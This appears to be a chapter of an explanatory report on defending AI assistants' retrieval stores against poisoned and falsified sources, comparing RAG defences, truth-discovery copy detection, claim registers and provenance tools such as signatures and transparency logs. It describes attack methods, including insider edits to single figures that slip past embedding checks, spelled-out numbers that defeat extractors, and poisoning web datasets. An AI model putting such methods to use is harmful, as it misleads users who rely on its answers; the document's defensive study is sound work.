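|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 53% | 60% / 38% | 34% / 59% |
| RobustRAG | 11% / 69% | 30% / 57% | 3% / 87% |
| RAGSentinel | 4% / 63% | 9% / 63% | 5% / 77% |

RAGSentinel stopped more attacks on two of the collections, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers on two. Removing half of the passages also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. With Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers on MS MARCO fell from 86% to 72%.

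With two false passages out of ten, the attack success rate stayed below 14%. With four, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly, so an honest majority is not enough in practice. The proof also requires the false passages to be clearly separated from the honest ones in the hidden state. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace there that an attacker can't erase, but their method measures how much a passage differs from the others, not whether it is true.

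Wang and colleagues built SecureCollaRAG for sources such as hospitals that keep separate records. It links similar documents in a graph, and a neural network trained on labelled examples scores the credibility of each one. A language model checks doubtful documents against common sense. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 78.8% to 5.2% on clinical notes, with DeepSeek-V3 as the answering model and less than half of the sources malicious. An attack that changes a few details in otherwise normal text still succeeded 27.1% of the time on Natural Questions.

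These rates count any answer that a language model judged wrong, so they include ordinary mistakes. The training examples also came from the subtle attack that Wang and colleagues later used in their tests, which probably helped the defence. Because the attackers did not coordinate, the results provide little evidence about one intruder who controls several sources.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

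A vote can give more weight to accurate sources, but an operator seldom knows in advance which ones they are. Truth discovery starts with a guess about each source's accuracy, uses it to estimate which values are true, then re-estimates each source's accuracy from those values and repeats.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) explains the method with five sources that list where five researchers work. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Source 4 copied source 3, and source 5 also copied source 3 but made one change.

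| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
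| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

With only the first three sources, a simple vote gets four researchers right and leaves a three-way tie for Carey. Accuracy can break the tie. Let A be the probability that a source gives the true value, and n the number of possible false values, each equally likely to appear as an error. A source's report then multiplies the odds in favour of its value by

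nA / (1 − A)

Dong and colleagues assume that n is 5 and that the first three sources are 97%, 60% and 40% accurate. The factors are then about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, so UC Irvine has a probability of about 92%.

Adding the two copies makes a simple vote worse. Sources 3, 4 and 5 now outvote the others on Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, and they are wrong each time. An algorithm has to find the copies before it can discount them. Agreement alone isn't a reliable sign of copying, because two accurate sources will often agree without having seen each other. Shared errors are much better evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong and independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

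If two sources with accuracies A₁ and A₂ are independent, the probability that they give the same false value is

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

If sources 3 and 4, each 40% accurate, are independent, the probability that they give the same false value for a researcher is 0.072. If one copies 80% of its values from the other, the probability rises to about 0.494, so each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by nearly seven. A shared true value multiplies them by only 2.2. Sources 3 and 4 share three errors and two true values, which, starting from even odds, puts the probability that they are independent below 0.1%. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three researchers but share no errors, and Dong and colleagues put the probability that they are independent at 92%.

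Real copying is harder to recognize. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, point out that a copier may copy only some of its content, reword it or update it late. A slow but independent source can look like a copier. They also describe sources that deliberately contradict another source, which can cancel an honest source's vote. Dong and colleagues assume in their basic model that copying between one pair of sources is independent of copying between any other pair. An attacker who coordinates a group of sources would violate that assumption.

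### When the copied value passes for the truth

The example depends on our already knowing where the researchers work. Suppose an algorithm starts by accepting the answer that most of the five sources give for each researcher. Sources 3 and 4 then appear to be right about everyone, and source 5 about four of the five. Source 1, which is right about everyone, appears to be right only about Stonebraker and Bernstein, and source 2 only about Bernstein.

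The search for copying also goes wrong. The false values that sources 3 and 4 share now count as true, so sharing them is only weak evidence of copying. Sources 1 and 2 agree that Dewitt works at Microsoft Research and Halevy at Google, and these correct values now look like two shared errors. With the same formulas, and accuracy capped at 97%, the probability of copying is about 53% for sources 3 and 4 but 81% for sources 1 and 2. The next round would give the honest sources even less weight.

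That result comes from a single step taken from a bad starting point, and a full algorithm may start elsewhere. The sources alone cannot show which starting point is right, but a reference fact can. If the operator confirms that Halevy works at Google, the three sources that placed him in Washington share an error again.

When publishers are accurate, one confirmed error that they share can be enough to indicate copying. Under the same assumptions, if two sources are each 99% accurate, a shared false value makes copying about 400 times as likely as independence. So if a compromised agency publishes one false rate and an advice site repeats it, the repetition strongly suggests that the site gets its figures from the agency. This inference requires someone to have first established that the rate is false.

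### One origin on many sites

Errors often spread this way without an attacker. Berti-Equille and colleagues mention a false 2008 report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy filing, which sent the airline's shares tumbling before anyone corrected it. The report was a 2002 newspaper story that had resurfaced online. Readers who checked several financial news services could have found the same mistake in each.

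The Pravda network does something similar on purpose. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. A system that counts web addresses could treat these sites as dozens of independent sources.

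Researchers have since disputed how much the network influences chatbots. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mainly on subjects that better sources had written little about. The gap between their figures and NewsGuard's is not surprising, because the two studies used different questions and some of NewsGuard's presupposed the false claim or asked for help spreading it. Neither study's figures describe the chatbots of late 2026, but both are compatible with the network being most effective on questions that few honest publishers have answered.

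In circular citation, a source cites copies of its own claim as evidence for that claim. In 2008 an American student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia. Newspapers and a book later used the name, and Wikipedia then cited published uses as evidence for it. An AI system that retrieved the Wikipedia page and the newspaper articles would have found sources that appeared to confirm one another. Only the dates and the page's edit history could have shown that Wikipedia used the name first.

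Repetition would matter less if language models recognized and discounted it, but the evidence that they do is weak. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

Models don't simply count passages either. In Quan and colleagues' test without a defence, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer 34% to 60% of the time when one of ten passages was false. Some of the other nine may not have addressed the question, so the false passage may not always have faced nine that contradicted it. Earlier experiments with invented endorsements also showed that a minority of documents could prevail by citing an authority. An operator therefore can't rely on the model to group and weight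 the passages, and should do both before the model receives them.

### Grading publishers over time

An operator can also keep a record of how reliable each publisher has been. SecureCollaRAG updates a source's reliability r after each round of questions with the formula

new r = β × old r + (1 − β) × average credibility of its latest documents

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the grade changes. On clinical notes, honest sources averaged 0.983 and malicious ones 0.009 when the false content was crude. With subtler changes, the averages were 0.818 and 0.287. The paper reports no grades for a source that turned malicious partway through.

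*Grading the Narrators*, a single-author preprint (Raja, July 2026), borrows a method that medieval Muslim scholars used to judge reports about the Prophet Muhammad. They judged each report by its *isnad*, the chain of people who had passed it on, and kept records of every narrator's reliability, a discipline called *rijal*. In Raja's framework, the narrators are the sources, programs and models that handle a claim on its way to the user.

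Each narrator has a grade for each subject, and a chain gets the grade of its weakest narrator. Agreement from an independent chain can raise a claim's grade, but only up to a limit. The system also checks the claim itself for contradictions, then serves it, sends it for review or quarantines it.

Raja tested this on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, some of which he had corrupted automatically. The system correctly identified as unreliable a model that corrupted 15% of its claims. It never graded the worst narrator, an old text-extraction program with an error rate of 18%. Raja says too few of that program's claims were in the grading data, but this is hard to reconcile with a design that assigned the extraction programs at random with equal probability. In one of the main comparisons, the system served no corrupted claims, but it served only 4.8% of all claims.

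The framework treats chains as independent if they share no narrator, model family or original source. Raja acknowledges that two chains could pass this check and still repeat the same mistake. He also leaves colluding agents out of scope, so the framework does not protect against an attacker who controls several seemingly separate narrators.

A publisher's good record doesn't rule out a recent compromise, because the record describes the people who controlled the publisher before. Raja identifies the same weakness in his own system for grading models. A new version of a model loses the old grade, but the grade carries over if the company running the model changes it without changing the version number. An agency's website has no version number that changes when someone else gets the passwords, so its record carries over too.

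The grade also reacts slowly. With β at 0.9, if a publisher with a perfect grade started publishing only falsehoods, its grade would take seven rounds to fall below 0.5, even if the system recognized every one. If one document in a hundred is false, the grade falls only from 1 to 0.999 in the first round. And if the system finds the false document credible, the grade doesn't fall at all.

Reacting faster can also mean serving fewer claims. Raja varied how much adverse evidence the system needed before it lowered a grade. With the lowest threshold, the system recovered the intended grades of two of the four narrators and served 7.1% of claims. With a higher threshold, it served 10% of claims but recovered none of the grades.

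A publisher's long record of accuracy can help an attacker. By Dong and colleagues' formula with five possible false values, a publisher that has been right 99.9% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of its figure by 4,995. Two independent publishers that are each right 90% of the time together multiply the odds by 45 × 45, or 2,025. If an attacker takes over the first publisher, its false figure outweighs the true one from the other two.

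An operator can prevent this by capping every publisher's accuracy at the estimated probability that nobody has compromised it. With a cap of 95%, the first publisher's factor falls to 95 and the other two outweigh it. But even the most reliable publisher then needs support from other origins before its claims are nearly certain, and many official figures have no other origin.

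## Checking one figure against a register of claims

A claim register is a table that lists each statement in a knowledge store and every document that makes it. An operator can use it to check one figure against every other document that gives it. Patil's RAGShield, the April 2026 preprint behind the $993 example, has two versions. The first relied on embeddings to find false documents, and the second showed that embeddings miss small changes to numbers and used a register instead.

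Both versions include an attack on the standard deduction, the amount of income a US taxpayer can subtract before working out federal income tax. An authorized insider changes the figure for a single person from $15,000 to $15,500 and leaves the rest of the page alone. The page still comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and has a valid signature.

### What the first version missed

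The first version combined digital signatures with insider checks, which used embeddings to look for new documents that contradicted established ones, lacked support from them or departed from their figures. Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Insider checks only | Both |
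|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger of signatures | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with valid credentials | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence and adds supporting documents | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Signatures alone worked no better against insiders than no defence did, because an insider's documents are properly signed. The rates without a defence are low, apparently because most of the 200 questions were unrelated to any planted document.

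Patil varied the detection thresholds over a wide range and still got no successful attacks and no false alarms. The preprint presents this as robustness, but these zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the planted documents may have been easy to distinguish from the honest ones.

A further test supports the less favourable reading. The insider replaced 20 existing passages with copies that changed one number, such as 1788 to 1789. This attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full system. Patil describes it as a complete failure of detection, since the insider checks skipped passages already in the store. The checks also rely on the store being mostly clean initially. When 5% of it was false before the system started, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and the rate rose to 12.9% when 10% was false.

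The first version of the preprint nevertheless reported that the defence caught the change to the standard deduction. This was one of ten scenarios reported as giving correct answers with the defence on, although Patil had assessed them without running them through a deployed model. For the second version, Patil measured the same edit and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9997 between the embeddings of the original and altered passages, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The distance between them is therefore about 0.0003, well below the detection threshold of 0.05. None of 174 altered passages reached that threshold.

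### Why a changed number hardly moves an embedding

Many embedding models compute a list of numbers for every token in a passage and then average the lists. If h₁ to h_N are the lists for N tokens, the embedding e is

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

An edit that changes one of these lists by δ changes the average by δ/N. Suppose the passage has 100 tokens, and δ is twice as long as e and at right angles to it. The embedding then moves sideways by 2% of its length, and the cosine similarity is about 1 − 0.02²/2, or 0.9998. The same change would reach a cosine distance of 0.05 only in a passage of about six tokens or fewer. In a real model, each token's list also depends on the surrounding tokens, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

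Embeddings handle numbers badly even in very short texts, so averaging is not the whole explanation. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on phrases such as "5 meters", which contain almost nothing else to dilute the number. Two widely used models placed 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking of quantities by closeness, the average score was 35.8 and the best was 50.3. Larger and newer models were not clearly better. Learning which parts of the embedding to emphasize raised the average by only three points.

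Full sentences give similar results. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models matched the question to the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they were exactly at chance.

A language model contains some information about a number's size before the passage is condensed into one embedding. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested this with Mistral-7B.

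In the 2026 preprint, a linear formula applied to the model's hidden state recovered the size of numbers from scientific papers with a median error of 19%. That is too coarse to distinguish the true standard deduction from the false one, because the two figures differ by only 3.3%.

A threshold low enough to flag a distance of 0.0003 would also flag almost any rewording. An ordinary text comparison between two versions of the same page finds a changed digit more reliably.

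### From a page to a verdict

The second version of RAGShield reads the numbers directly, breaking each numerical statement into an entity, an attribute, a value and a unit. The altered page might yield "standard deduction, single person", "amount", "15,500" and "dollars".

A claim's value is fairly easy to find with patterns for dollar amounts and percentages, but its entity is harder to find because a tax worksheet may name it only in a heading several lines away. Carrying the last named entity forward through the text labelled just 40.5% of claims. After Patil added more patterns and a second pass that also uses later text, the system labelled 2,200 of 2,205 claims, or 99.8%. Some of those labels could be wrong, since the percentage counts every claim that received one.

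The system then looks up the same entity and attribute in a register built from the store itself, and calculates the share of other sources that give the same value. It returns one of four verdicts. Broadly, a claim is verified if other sources support it, unverified if there is too little to compare it with, and disputed or suspicious if they conflict with it.

In the standard deduction example, suppose the register holds three other publications that originally gave the figure as $15,000. The result of the check depends on how many of them the insider has also changed.

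| Other publications changed | Sources for $15,500 | Sources for $15,000 | Majority value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | $15,000 |
| One | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | $15,000 |
| Two | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | $15,500 |
| All three | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | $15,500 |

The register therefore needs an honest majority, like any other vote among sources. A false majority can also do extra damage, because when a claim is disputed or suspicious, RAGShield replaces the passage with the most trusted one that contains the majority value. In the last two rows, it could replace an honest page with a false one.

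Patil tested registers with three sources and varied how many were false. Detection was 83.3% with no false sources or one, 87.5% with two and 45.8% with three. The small rise with two false sources is not an improvement because, according to the preprint, it came from extra disagreement that set off more alarms, some of them possibly against the correct value. If all three false sources had repeated the page's false figure, there would have been no disagreement to detect, so the alarms in the 45.8% presumably came from cases where the false figures did not match.

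The method takes little time to run. Patil estimates that building a register from 100,000 documents would take about 12 minutes, and that checking one question's passages adds about 8 milliseconds.

### Testing the perfect score

For the main test, Patil generated 430 attacks from 2,742 passages in IRS publications. None succeeded against the register, while 81.6% succeeded against a defence based only on embeddings. On an artificial collection, the register stopped all 100 attacks. Embedding-only detection, which was the first version's method according to the second, missed 79 of those 100.

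The embedding defence still stopped nearly a fifth of the attacks on IRS text. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the preprint, in which none of 100 altered passages from real IRS documents crossed the detection threshold.

The perfect score depends on how Patil chose the attacks. Each attack altered a figure that appeared in at least two places, so an unaltered copy was available to contradict it. The experiment shows that the lookup works under this condition, but it did not test figures that appear only once.

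Detection fell to 69.1% when the simulated attacker wrote numbers in ways meant to defeat the patterns. The extractor handled look-alike digits and amounts split across sentences. It missed every amount that was spelled out in words, abbreviated (as in "$15.5K") or given as a percentage of last year's figure. The 69.1% is an average over 139 tests of seven methods, so it depends on how often Patil tried each one. An attacker who knew the results would use only the three methods that worked every time.

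Patil points out that an assistant may also struggle to use a number in these forms. That is plausible for TinyLlama, the 1.1-billion-parameter model in the preprint's end-to-end test, but a leading model of late 2026 should have no trouble with "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars". Converting words to digits first would let the check handle some of these forms.

A language model could read such formats too. Patil argues against using one to compare figures because it is slower, makes mistakes with close values and may accept a false figure if a passage calls it an official adjustment. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for reports written by research agents, gives some idea of the error rate. Its language model checker correctly judged 88.5% of claims that researchers had negated or whose numbers they had changed, at $0.95 per thousand claims. A sensible compromise, which Patil suggests as future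 work, is to have a language model extract the figures and ordinary code compare them.

Even a perfect extractor of numbers would miss false statements that contain no numbers. In one of the first version's scenarios, for example, a page said taxpayers needed no documents to claim a home office deduction. The mix of claims also mattered in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), where a verifier checked memos written by AI agents against an official store of facts and against the source texts. Matching against the fact store accounted for 74.6% of the false claims detected in Codex's memos, but only 34% to 38% in those by Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Most of the others required a search of the source text.

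The false positive test is the weakest part of the evaluation. Patil ran the system on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures and got no false alarms. The extractor found nothing to check, so the system never consulted the register. An operator therefore cannot use this result to estimate how many honest tax pages the system would flag.

Honest tax pages will appear to contradict each other if the extractor gives two different figures the same label. One IRS page gives the 2025 standard deduction as $15,750 for a single person, $23,625 for the head of a household and $31,500 for a married couple filing jointly. It adds $2,000 for a single person who is blind or at least 65, and has a separate formula for dependants. An IRS table for staff lists four amounts for a single person, from $12,950 in 2022 to $15,750 in 2025. These four could be confused because the entity, attribute,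 value and unit don't include a year unless the label contains one.

### When the correct figure changes

In the end-to-end test, TinyLlama answered eight questions about government figures. It got none right when it read the altered passages and seven right when RAGShield replaced them. The one failure came from a mismatch between "$185.00" and "$185".

However, some answers the test counts as correct were already obsolete. The $15,000 deduction matches the figure the IRS (2024) announced in October 2024 for the 2025 tax year, in an announcement now marked as historical. A law signed on 4 July 2025 raised that year's deduction to $15,750, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*.

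The test also treats $19,000 as a false value for the annual gift tax exclusion, the amount a person can give someone each year before gift tax rules apply. It was the official figure for 2025, and the IRS (2025) kept it for 2026. Similarly, the test treats $24,500 as a false limit for contributions to a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan, but the IRS's *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500* (2025) confirms that it is the official limit for 2026. A person who asked in April 2026 about that year's 401(k) limit would have got the right answer from the supposedly poisoned passage and the 2025 limit from the protected system.

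RAGShield uses a calendar of authorized changes to try to separate lawful updates from attacks. The calendar records when each kind of figure normally changes, such as October or November for many tax amounts, and a change at any other time goes to a person for review. On the artificial collection, the calendar alone stopped 22 of 100 attacks, mainly ones involving a changed year.

The July 2025 law would have triggered a false alarm because it changed the deduction outside the usual months. A reviewer could have cleared it by reading the law. Delays can also cause false alarms. The 2026 retirement limits came out on 13 November 2025, later than normal because of a government shutdown, according to Foley & Lardner's *Better Late Than Never*. An operator can widen the permitted period to allow for delays, but this gives an attacker more time to act without triggering an alarm.

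A check on the publication date won't catch an attacker who publishes a false figure when a change is due. For example, an insider might publish a 2026 deduction of $16,500 in October 2025, when the true figure is $16,100. Other pages may still show the old figure of $15,750, which conflicts with both. The register can't help tell the true figure from the false one until honest pages with the new figure appear.

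Limiting the size of permitted changes wouldn't help much in this case. Between the 2022 and 2026 tax years, the lawful increases in the single person's deduction ranged from $350 to $900, and the insider's original change of $500 falls within that range. An attacker could also move a figure a little further from the truth at each annual update, a problem that Patil leaves to future work.

An operator could require every new value to cite the decision that authorized it, rather than rely on the month. This would stop an insider who can edit a web page but can't alter the decision, though not someone who can change the decision before the agency publishes it.

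### Five publications from one agency

All five publications in Patil's main test come from the IRS. In the preprint, Patil counts different publication channels as independent sources even when they repeat the same determination. In October 2025, for example, a single document, Revenue Procedure 2025-32, detailed the 2026 adjustments to more than 60 tax provisions. The figures in web pages, form instructions and taxpayer guides can all come from it.

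The register can still catch an insider who has access to only some of these channels. Someone who steals a web editor's password may be able to change one guide but not the other four, and the register would show the discrepancy. This attack is realistic, and embeddings would probably miss it.

If the insider changes the figure at its origin, all five publications repeat the false figure, and the register returns "verified". A page that still gives the true figure would then be the one in dispute. Because all five publications copied a single determination, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that determination alone.

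Patil proposes combining registers from several agencies to get more independent sources. The example is the Social Security wage base, the maximum earnings subject to Social Security tax, which both the IRS and the Social Security Administration (SSA) publish. But the SSA determines that amount and the IRS repeats it, so comparing the two would expose an altered IRS page but not a false figure that the SSA itself had issued.

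The preprint also recommends checking the register regularly against authoritative sources. For an official figure, that source is usually the publisher that may be compromised. The 2025 standard deduction is a partial exception, because Congress raised it in a statute whose text the IRS does not control. The IRS announced the $16,100 figure for 2026 as an annual inflation adjustment, so a register filled only with IRS publications would have no separate record of it.

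## What signatures and provenance records prove

The false $993 page would pass a provenance check because it carries the right agency's valid signature. In Patil's tests, signatures alone gave no protection against insiders. Provenance records can still limit who publishes a falsehood and make the falsehood harder to hide afterwards.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short code computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that code. Changing $943 to $993 on a page barely changes the page's embedding but gives it a completely different hash.

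A digital signature links a hash to a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key, which anyone can use to check signatures:

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = valid or invalid

Here m is the page, H(m) is its hash, and s is the signature. An attestation is a signed statement about an item, for example about who issued it or which program produced it.

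| Record | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The item is unchanged since someone recorded the hash | Who wrote it, or whether it was true at the time |
| Signature | Someone with this private key signed this exact item | Whether the key's owner meant to sign it, or whether it is true |
| Build attestation | This process made the item from this source | Whether the source was what its authors intended |
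| Trusted timestamp | The item existed by this time | Whether a rule in it was in force then |
| Public log entry | The publisher issued the item where others can see it | Whether an authority lawfully adopted it |

Whoever holds the private key can sign a falsehood, and the signature will be valid. Neither signing nor verification checks whether the page is true, so the agency's key produces an equally valid signature whether the true rate is $943 or $993.

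A signature helps against attackers who can't sign. In the earlier calculation, a publisher with a 5% chance of being compromised gave odds of 19 to 1 that its figure was right. Suppose three of those five percentage points come from outsiders who could alter the website but don't have the key, and two come from people who could sign. An operator who accepts only signed pages rejects the outsiders' version, so the odds for a signed page rise to 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5 to 1. If everyone likely to compromise the publisher can sign, the odds stay at 19 to 1.

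### When the recorded version is already false

Some large image collections used to train AI models are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that many of the listed domains had expired and were for sale. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections.

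A stored hash is a good defence here. If the maintainers include each picture's hash in the list when they compile it, a user can discard any picture that no longer matches. The drawback is false alarms, because a website that resizes or recompresses an honest picture also changes its hash.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that checking a hash would not detect. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, and many AI developers train on them. Someone who makes a false edit to a page just before it is copied may get that edit into the permanent snapshot, even if volunteers remove it from the live page minutes later. The snapshot's hash then matches the false version. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have affected about 6.5% of articles. They suggested copying pages in random order or giving volunteers time to correct recent edits before the pages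 are copied.

The benefits assistant has the same problem with timing. If the operator records a hash of each agency page in January, a page falsified in March will no longer match its hash. But if the page was already false in January, it will pass the check until the agency corrects it, and the correction will be flagged as a mismatch.

### Requiring several signers

The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to protect software updates when an attacker may have broken into the server or stolen a key. It divides signing among four roles. The root role lists the valid keys, and the targets role signs the list of files and their hashes. The snapshot role records which lists belong together, and the timestamp role confirms at short intervals that the lists are current.

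Important roles can require several signatures. *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF* (Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a root role that requires signatures from three of six keys, each stored on a hardware device that its holder keeps offline. A thief with one key can't authorize an update alone, and the root role can replace the stolen key.

Suppose a publisher requires three signatures out of five, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker has any given key. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least three keys is about 0.12%. If there is also a 1% chance that one event compromises all five signers, such as an order from a dishonest director, the figure rises to about 1.1%. Adding more signers from the same office would barely lower it.

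TUF prevents an attacker who breaks into the server or steals a single key from issuing a false update. It also stops an attacker from passing off an old version as the latest. It's less useful for exposing a falsehood later, because it validates only the current version and deliberately rejects older ones. TUF relies on the signers to catch false statements, and a signer who approves a file without reading it protects only against key theft.

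### Recording how a file was made

A file that a publisher's staff wrote in good faith may be altered before release. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software gets from source code to a finished package. Its records list the source, the service that built the package and the build settings.

At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. This protects against an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't produce a record that points to the genuine source. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other, so that no build can tamper with another or access the key used to sign the records.

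A build record is useful only if the user compares it with the source and builder they expected. That comparison can expose an unusual pipeline. But if the source itself is malicious, an uncompromised build service will turn it into a malicious package and record the process accurately.

Independent rebuilders can catch some of what the records miss by building the package again from the same source on their own machines. If the build process is reproducible, any difference from the original suggests that one of the builds went wrong. Few published facts can be checked this way. Anyone can recalculate an annual increase that follows a fixed formula from a public price index, but nobody can recalculate a rate that an official chose freely.

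### Public logs and different pages for different readers

A compromised agency might send the AI assistant a page that lists $993 and send everyone else a page that lists $943. Both pages would have valid signatures, and claimants and journalists would never see the false figure.

An append-only log makes this harder. It is a public list to which publishers can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, this gives

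root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and the reader calculates the root from them. Such a proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. The operator signs each new root, and a similar short proof shows that the new log still contains everything in the old one.

Suppose the assistant accepts a page only with proof that it is in the log. The agency then has to log the $993 page, and anyone who reads the agency's entries will find two versions of the page. The attacker could try to avoid this by bribing the log's operator to keep two logs, one for the assistant and one for everyone else. Each log would be consistent by itself. But if the assistant compares its root with another reader's, they will find that the operator signed two different roots for the same log at the same length, which proves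 deception.

The chance of detecting a false log depends heavily on who compares roots. If the attacker shows the false log to 1% of readers, ten randomly chosen readers who compare roots have only about a 10% chance of noticing. The targeted assistant would notice by comparing its root with that of a single reader who had seen the other log. If the agency tells everybody $993, comparing roots gives no warning, although the log preserves the date on which the agency first published that figure.

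Web browsers already rely on a system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. A certificate ties a web address to a public key, and an issuer that makes a false one lets an attacker impersonate the site. This happened to Google in 2011 after a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer. Logging lets the owner of the address find a false certificate, but it doesn't stop an issuer from making one.

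Public logs help catch unauthorized certificates only if the address's owner checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian issuer, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025.

Sigstore applies the same idea to software. Developers prove who they are by logging in to an existing account, and Sigstore gives them a certificate that expires within minutes. It also records each signature in a public log. Developers therefore have no long-lived key for a thief to steal. Someone who takes over the account can still sign, so developers need to watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

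SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, extends logging to signed statements about products in general. An issuer submits a statement to a transparency service, which checks it against a registration policy and returns a signed receipt. An AI system could refuse any statement without a receipt, which would prevent a publisher from giving it statements in secret. The designers accept that a dishonest issuer can still register a false statement, but the receipt makes the issuer answerable for it if an auditor later reads the entries and discovers that it is false.

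### Photographs and scientific claims

Content credentials attach a provenance record to a single picture, video or document, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program signs a statement of how it made or changed the file, together with a hash of the content. If someone then alters the picture without recording the edit, it no longer matches the hash, and a newsroom that checks the credentials can reject it. If the photographer staged the scene, the credentials will still be valid, and only a person who knows about the event can expose the deception. Missing credentials prove little, because many authentic files never had any and anyone can remove them.

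A nanopublication contains one scientific claim in machine-readable form and records the evidence behind it, who published it and when. Its identifier usually includes a hash of the contents, and the publisher can sign the nanopublication. Nobody can then change the claim without detection, but the publisher can still sign a false one.

Nanopublications suit knowledge graphs, where a bare triple doesn't record its origin. They could also help an operator count origins instead of pages. If five claims cite the same experiment as their evidence, the operator can treat them as one report. Readers have to check for retractions themselves, because an author withdraws a claim by publishing another nanopublication and the old one stays valid as a record.

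### A forged amendment to a city's code

Signed publishing is especially useful for norms because readers usually need the exact wording and the date it applied. The Open Law Library, a US charity that helps governments publish their laws, worked with university researchers on The Archive Framework (TAF). TAF combines TUF's signatures with Git, a program that keeps every version of a set of files.

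In TAF, one repository (a Git archive) holds the text of the law, and another holds signed records of which version is official. A program called the updater checks every new version in order, including its signatures and any legal dates the publisher has attached. Users can therefore find out what the published law was on a particular day in 2023. On the archive of the City of San Mateo in California, verifying all 3,346 signed versions took about 21 seconds, and an ordinary update takes less than a third of a second.

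Suppose a city's code gives residents 30 days to appeal against a fine, and an attacker wants an AI assistant to tell residents they have only 10. The city requires three signatures for any amendment. The table follows the attack through the defences that Vaderna and colleagues describe.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A password for the hosting account | Changes 30 to 10 in the text | The updater finds no signed record of the change and keeps the last valid version |
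| The same password | Also edits the record of the official version | The signatures no longer match, so the updater rejects it |
| The password and one signer's key | Signs the edited record | The record has one of three signatures, so the updater rejects it |
| The password and the snapshot and timestamp keys | Brings back an old version of the code | The version numbers or hashes don't match, so the updater rejects it |
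| Enough keys for every role | Signs the amendment properly | The updater accepts it and raises no alarm |

The result in the row for one stolen key depends on how many signatures the city requires. TAF's designers encourage publishers to require several, but a city that required only one would publish the forgery.

Vaderna and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to obtain enough keys, because different people hold them on separate devices. That's a reasonable defence against a thief, but a corrupt issuing office already employs the keyholders. Its director could tell three of them that the council has shortened the appeal period, and they might sign in good faith. In the usual procedure, TAF prompts staff to insert their keys and automates the rest. This makes publishing easy, but it doesn't require the signers to compare the amendment with what the council passed.

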